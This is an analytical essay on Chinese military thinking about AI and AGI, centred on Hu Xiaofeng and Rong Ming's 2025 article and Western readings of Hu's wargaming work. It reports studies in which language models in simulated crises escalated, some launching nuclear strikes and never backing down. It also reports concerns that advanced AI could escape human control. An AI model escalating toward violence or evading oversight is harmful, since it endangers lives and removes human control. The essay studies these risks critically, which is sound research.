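Suppose each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. If both are 70% sure of winning, their estimates add up to 1.4, which is more than 1 plus their combined losses, or 1.2, so no settlement satisfies both. If better intelligence brings their estimates down to 55% and 50%, the sum falls to 1.05 and they can settle. This is less likely to happen if an army can't check how its system reached an estimate, because it may trust the 70% that it wanted to hear.

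Now let both sides know the true odds, so that p + q = 1, but let whoever attacks first gain an extra chance f of winning. Each compares a settlement with attacking first, and the condition becomes

2f ≤ c + d

With the same costs, a first-strike advantage of more than 10 percentage points rules out a stable settlement even though nobody has miscalculated. Rong and Hu are therefore right that better information alone would not end war.

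The weakest part of their argument is the assumption that AGI would create such an advantage. They infer it from the speed and numbers of autonomous weapons, but defenders could have fast swarms too. In Ukraine, cheap drones have often made it harder for either army to gather troops and advance. Attack can also be easier than defense without giving an advantage to whoever strikes first. For example, nothing reliably stops a large nuclear missile attack, but a country with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate after one. The danger depends on whether AGI could find and destroy the forces a country needs to strike back.

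Their worry about proliferation is better supported. They note that small and medium-sized countries are already buying drones in large numbers, and they expect countries that have fallen behind to deploy immature AGI weapons. Such weapons would add to the fog of war even if the most advanced systems were reliable.

### The ultimate deterrent and the authority to fire

Rong and Hu define an ultimate deterrent as one so powerful that nobody can use it, like nuclear weapons under mutually assured destruction. They doubt that AGI could fill this role, because it lacks empathy, leaves little time for maneuver and is hard for an adversary to assess. They argue that AGI will deter much less if commanders don't give it the authority to fire, but that giving it this authority means machines with no stake in human life will decide who lives and dies.

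The first half of the dilemma is too strong. Nuclear deterrence has worked with people making the decision, because an adversary expects them to survive an attack and respond. Withholding authority from machines weakens a deterrent mainly when an attack would be over before anyone could respond. There are also arrangements between the two options Rong and Hu consider. A person can approve each shot (a human in the loop) or supervise the machine and stop it if necessary (a human on the loop). A ship's crew can let its defenses shoot down incoming missiles automatically while keeping control over attacks on other ships. The hard cases are those where the machine acts too fast for a person to supervise it effectively and a mistake could start a war.

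Rong and Hu support their doubts with research in which language models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks" from a neutral position. They attribute the research to Cornell University, but the translator explains that the researchers came from Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northeastern and the Hoover Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative. Cornell only hosted the website where the researchers had posted an early version. The press often made the same mistake.

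*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, tested five language models in three scenarios: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral start with no crisis. In each simulation, one model played all eight fictional countries for 14 days. Each day, every country could send messages and choose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers scored each action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for nonviolent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack.

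All five models escalated. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to about 26. Nuclear strikes were rare, but some models launched them even in this scenario. "Neutral" described only the starting situation. Some countries had ambitions and grievances written into their instructions, so the result was less strange than Rong and Hu's wording makes it sound.

Later work supports the general finding but shows that escalation isn't a fixed property of these models. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected their responses. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reused the design of an earlier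 escalation experiment and greatly reduced escalation with two simple interventions. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer models play rival nuclear powers and found that none ever gave way, even under severe pressure. A commander would have good reason not to let such a model decide whether to fire, but these results come from invented crises and depend heavily on how the researchers set them up.

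Rong and Hu then ask, but do not answer, whether people could control an AGI once it surpassed them. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who has said he knows of no case of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

### Human nature and human control

Rong and Hu then ask whether AGI would change the nature of war. They wonder whether a fight between machines would still be war, and whether a wargame could settle a conflict before it began. The second idea is close to Hu's own work, but his view of war as a complex system gives a reason to doubt it. Both governments would have to trust the same model of the war, and one that disliked the result could blame the model. The loser would also have to make real concessions because of a simulated defeat.

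Rong and Hu also borrow the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that a machine with command of language would not need killer robots because it could persuade people to do the shooting. Deepfakes and false reports might break a country's will to fight without bloodshed. The two conclude that the form of war may change but it will still mean forcing an enemy to submit. They believe war's essence lies in "human nature", which they define through culture, history, behavior and values, and think AI can hardly reproduce in full.

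From this they argue that AI must remain under human control and be "aligned" with human values. One of their reasons is that people might misuse AI in a moment of passion. The translator finds this logic strange, since human passion seems a poor argument for human control. The argument makes more sense if control means a chain of command in which several people must agree, so that one angry officer can't act alone. Their other reason is that humans train AI and pass their biases on to it. Human supervisors may share those biases, though, so oversight helps only if somebody checks the system against outside evidence.

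They don't discuss a further difficulty with alignment. If culture and history shape human values, two enemies may each build an AGI aligned with its own side's values, and the two systems could still fight a war.

### Theory and practice

Rong and Hu finally ask whether AGI could overturn the theory of war. They report that people have fed classic works into language models and received analyses with some original ideas. But they argue that war is also a practical science, and that AGI is "fundamentally incapable" of grasping its practical side.

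This is their boldest claim about the limits of machines, and Hu's career makes it hard to defend in full. The PLA builds wargames because it believes officers who have never fought can learn something practical from simulated war. A program that plays the same games thousands of times should be able to learn some of it too, as the vehicles that stopped driving ahead of their infantry suggest. Officers have experience that the program lacks, such as leading frightened or exhausted people and answering for their deaths. The claim is more convincing as a point about responsibility than as a prediction of what machines won't be able to do.

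Much of this continues the argument of 2017. Both texts treat human judgment as the hardest thing to put into a machine, and in 2025 Rong and Hu still hope for AI as a partner that can stimulate a commander's "tactical imagination". But while Hu and his co-authors looked in 2017 for ways to make machines understand a battle and decide for themselves, Rong and Hu asked in 2025 what people should refuse to hand over even to a machine that could do both. The shift may not be Hu's alone, since the 2017 text was a technical survey and the 2025 text was a newspaper essay with Rong as first author, and they had different co-authors and readers. The concern had also reached the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, by November 2026, when an essay there warned that the most advanced models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints.

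## How Western analysts have used Hu's work

English-language writers have presented Hu in very different ways. Dean Cheng described Hu as an organizer of wargames, and Elsa Kania described Hu as a researcher who was bringing AI into them. The translator of the 2025 article saw Hu as a strategic thinker whom the West had overlooked. Some of the boldest claims about Chinese military AI seem to fit Hu but come from other PLA writers.

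### Hu as an organizer

Cheng's article for War on the Rocks appeared a year before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol and does not discuss AI. Cheng gives Hu much of the credit for making computer wargames useful to the PLA. Some of that credit may belong to the institution, since another chief designer with the same high-level support might also have succeeded.

Official media also often tell a program's story through one devoted engineer, which may have influenced Cheng's account. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) cites a similar series of stories from December 2015 about Liu Zhong of the National University of Defense Technology, who was adding AI to the PLA's command systems.

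Cheng says more about what the PLA wanted from its games. They were meant to speed up decisions, because a networked battlefield leaves no time for delay, and to accustom commanders to deciding with incomplete information. These aims are in tension, since a commander can often reduce his uncertainty by waiting for another report. Later arguments about AI in command center on the same tension.

### The AI blue force

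*Battlefield Singularity*, which Kania wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how Hu and other researchers were studying ways for AI to make wargames more realistic and play the blue force. According to Kania, Hu had also begun to work on simulations of intelligentized warfare and on AI to help commanders make decisions. She adds that he researched AI as a visiting scholar at the University of California from about 1987 to 1990, so he knew the field long before AlphaGo.

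Kania describes Hu's work on command using his own writing, including an article on the Go match that the PLA's newspaper published on March 24, 2016, nine days after the last game. She cites two other NDU professors, Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya, on the blue force. They were in a good position to know, since Guo directed the department where Hu had served as deputy director. Another NDU academic told Kania that Hu was researching simulation and wargaming. Her account is probably right, but it is better evidence of what Hu's colleagues were planning than of how Hu himself imagined a computer opponent.

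Kania also suggested that the PLA might build its own version of Deep Green. Her evidence was the number of Chinese articles about Deep Green and a question about it from an NDU academic, which show only curiosity about the program.

In her 2019 China Brief article, Kania wrote that the AI blue force could help the PLA evaluate the military balance against a powerful adversary, as well as train officers. This second use is riskier because playing more games can make a wrong answer look more certain. Suppose a red plan beats the computer in 80 of 100 games. The margin of error from chance is about eight percentage points either way, and playing 10,000 games would cut it to less than one. But if the game gives American air defenses half their real strength, all 10,000 games contain that error.

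Kania asked whether the PLA might overestimate how far lessons from games apply to real war, and whether intelligentized warfare might make countries more likely to misjudge the military balance. Rong and Hu gave a similar warning about overconfidence in 2025.

### "Not by a war but by a game"

In June 2017, Kania wrote that the PLA had traditionally learned from other nations' wars, but its current thinking on AI had been influenced "not by a war but by a game". She repeated the claim in *Battlefield Singularity* that November. A reader might assume that the claim drew on Hu's work, since he had written about both AlphaGo and wargames.

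Kania bases the passage on sources other than Hu. She cites the summary of the PLA's 2016 workshop on the match, an article by Yuan Yi of the Academy of Military Science, and a newspaper commentary by Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao that compared a Go board to a battlefield. The commentary appeared on June 8, 2017, three days after Kania first published the claim, so it illustrates the idea but can't have been its origin.

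The best support for the claim comes later in the same report. In August 2016 the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission published an article on building a joint command system. The article cited AlphaGo's victory as proof of AI's "tremendous potential" in command, planning and decision support. Because the department is an official body and was writing about its own responsibilities, its article is stronger evidence of the PLA's intentions than one by a professor.

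However, Kania's report shows that the PLA was interested in AI before the match. Pang Hongliang of the NDU had published a book on intelligentized warfare in the early 2000s. In January 2016, six weeks before AlphaGo played Lee, he wrote in the PLA's newspaper that an AI-driven military revolution was beginning. Chinese missile engineers had been writing about "intelligentization" since about 2004. PLA researchers were also following the Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy to preserve America's military lead through AI and robotics. Kania later traced the PLA's use of expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists, to the late 1980s.

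AlphaGo therefore seems to have given urgency and a wider audience to ideas that already existed. Kania's wording came closer to this in 2019, when she called the program "an inspiration of sorts" for the PLA's new direction in wargaming. In *Command Confrontation*, Kania (2025) also gives real wars a large part in the longer history, writing that the 1991 Gulf War and NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo drew the PLA's attention to theories of command. Hu's career fits this account, since he had been building wargames for almost two decades when AlphaGo appeared.

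### The battlefield "singularity"

The title of Kania's 2017 report comes from an idea she attributes to "certain PLA thinkers". They expected AI to speed up decisions and combat until the human mind could no longer keep pace, a point they called a "singularity" on the battlefield. People would then be unable to approve each action, but they would keep final authority and continue to plan and command while machines did most of the fighting.

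Kania's notes on the singularity idea all cite one article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College, published on March 18, 2016, three days after the Go match ended. The idea was not Hu's, although he wrote about the same match that week.

Defending a ship against missiles is one case where Chen Hanghui's argument works. If ten missiles approach at one kilometer per second and the ship's radar detects them 30 kilometers away, the crew has 30 seconds. An officer who needs five seconds to approve each shot can approve only six, which leaves four missiles without a decision. A faster computer doesn't help as long as the officer is the slowest part of the process.

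A theater commander who has to decide whether a landing in the south is a feint faces Hu's problem of situation understanding. The answer may depend on whether the enemy's reserves board their ships over the next two days. A computer can read each report in a millisecond, but it still has to wait for the reports, and the enemy may be faking some of the evidence.

Chen Hanghui and Hu can therefore both be right about different kinds of decisions. Their views conflict when someone applies the argument about speed to a whole campaign. Kania raises that possibility when she writes that the PLA may focus on AI for command at the operational and even strategic levels, and may try to make decisions there at machine speed. Hu's work gives a reason to doubt that speed would bring much advantage in those decisions.

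By 2025, though, Hu accepted part of the argument for a singularity. He and Rong Ming expected machines to outpace people but saw this as a danger.

Other PLA writers had doubts too. Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao, who found Go and war "quite similar", also wrote that armies would struggle to collect enough data about an enemy to train their systems. They thought the art of command was still beyond automation. Kania reports these doubts in a different part of her report from the comparison with Go, and quoting only the comparison makes the commentary sound more enthusiastic than it was.

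Kania looked at the PLA's habits of command as well as its theories. Senior PLA officers tend to keep decisions to themselves, and sometimes bypass intermediate commanders to direct small units. If they distrust their subordinates, they might find a machine more reliable, but they might also be as reluctant to hand authority to a machine as to a junior officer. Kania left the question open but thought the PLA was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon. In 2025, Kania described the PLA as trying to balance central control with commanders' initiative on an uncertain battlefield.

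### The translator's argument

In 2026, the translator of Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* used the article to argue about whether China is trying to build AGI. Most Western experts thought the Chinese government was more interested in spreading existing AI through the economy. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, acknowledged that he could not see into China's defense sector. The translator offered the article as a source on that sector and complained that Western analysts had neglected it. Until then, a newsletter had mentioned it briefly and a specialist blog had published a partial translation with errors.

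Part of the argument is about the Chinese term 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", a much less ambitious idea. The translator criticized another analyst, Matthew Johnson, for reading it as AGI in Chinese policy documents where it more likely meant general-purpose AI. Rong and Hu write the Chinese term once and then use "AGI" in Roman letters, which the translator takes as a sign that they mean the more ambitious idea.

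This evidence is good but not conclusive. Rong and Hu also call large language models "a representative form of AGI", and some of the dangers they describe, such as deepfakes, already existed in 2025. They seem to use the term for both current systems and a future machine that could surpass people. They clearly mean the future machine when they ask whether humans could control it.

The translator concludes that it is wrong to assume nobody in "the uppermost echelons in China" is thinking strategically about AGI. The article shows such thinking at the NDU, but not what the PLA's top commanders or the country's leaders believe. It also contains no evidence of a military program to build AGI. The PLA could worry about AGI, or about an enemy's surprise attack with it, without trying to build it.

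### How far one professor speaks for an army

Hu's standing is the first reason to treat him as more than an individual author. According to the translator, Xi Jinping personally signed the order giving Hu a military merit citation. But Hu's rank, major general, is the lowest of the PLA's three ranks of general, and his known posts were in teaching, research and simulation. Kania warned in 2017 that the PLA's technical officers might see AI differently from the officers who command troops.

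Kania also qualified her own conclusions. She wrote that the PLA was still at an early stage of speculation and experiment, with no formal AI strategy that she could identify. She also wrote that it had no consensus on how AI would change war, a judgment she based partly on conversations with PLA academics, including some at the NDU. Her evidence came from open sources, which were likely to miss some research, and she called the analysis "somewhat speculative".

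Publication in the PLA's newspaper adds some weight to the 2025 article, because editors check that the paper's contents fit military and Party positions. Their approval means officers may discuss an argument, but it doesn't make the argument policy. On May 7, 2020, the same section of PLA Daily (2020) that later carried Rong and Hu's article printed a warning about military AI on a page headed "contending views" (观点争鸣). Its author feared that human supervision could weaken or disappear, even in strategic decisions, and that shorter decision times would tempt countries to strike first. Rong and Hu raised both fears again almost five years later, so their concern about human control was not unusual in the PLA, although their attention to AGI may have been.

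Another outside study, *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022), published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes a "vigorous debate" among Chinese researchers about where intelligentized warfare belongs in the history of war. It takes one of its definitions from Li Shijiang and others at the Joint Operations College, so Hu was not the only authority even in his own college.

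*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that China's government and strategists were confident that AI could help the PLA catch up with or surpass the United States. It cites as an example Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. Liu sounds far more eager than Rong and Hu. His views probably had more influence over what the PLA funded, because he directed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, which guides defense research.

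RAND (2026) analyzed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-affiliated journals, published between January 2024 and July 2025, along with senior officers' statements and press reports. A sample this wide would make it easier to see whether an idea like the singularity was common in PLA writing or belonged to a single author. But counting articles can mislead, because officers who repeat an official phrase do not provide independent evidence for it.

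Hu's articles on wargaming deserve more weight than an ordinary professor's because he built the systems he wrote about and the PLA used them. His article on AGI isn't linked to anything the PLA is known to have built. The translator found no follow-up to it, and reported that PLA writing on AI in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

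That silence may mean that the PLA had little interest in AGI or that it kept its work secret. Kania noted that one of the PLA's main institutes for command systems revealed little about its activities, perhaps because they were sensitive. Liu Zhong's command project is much better documented. His team began its research in 2006, and by December 2015 it had reportedly given some units a new system to try.
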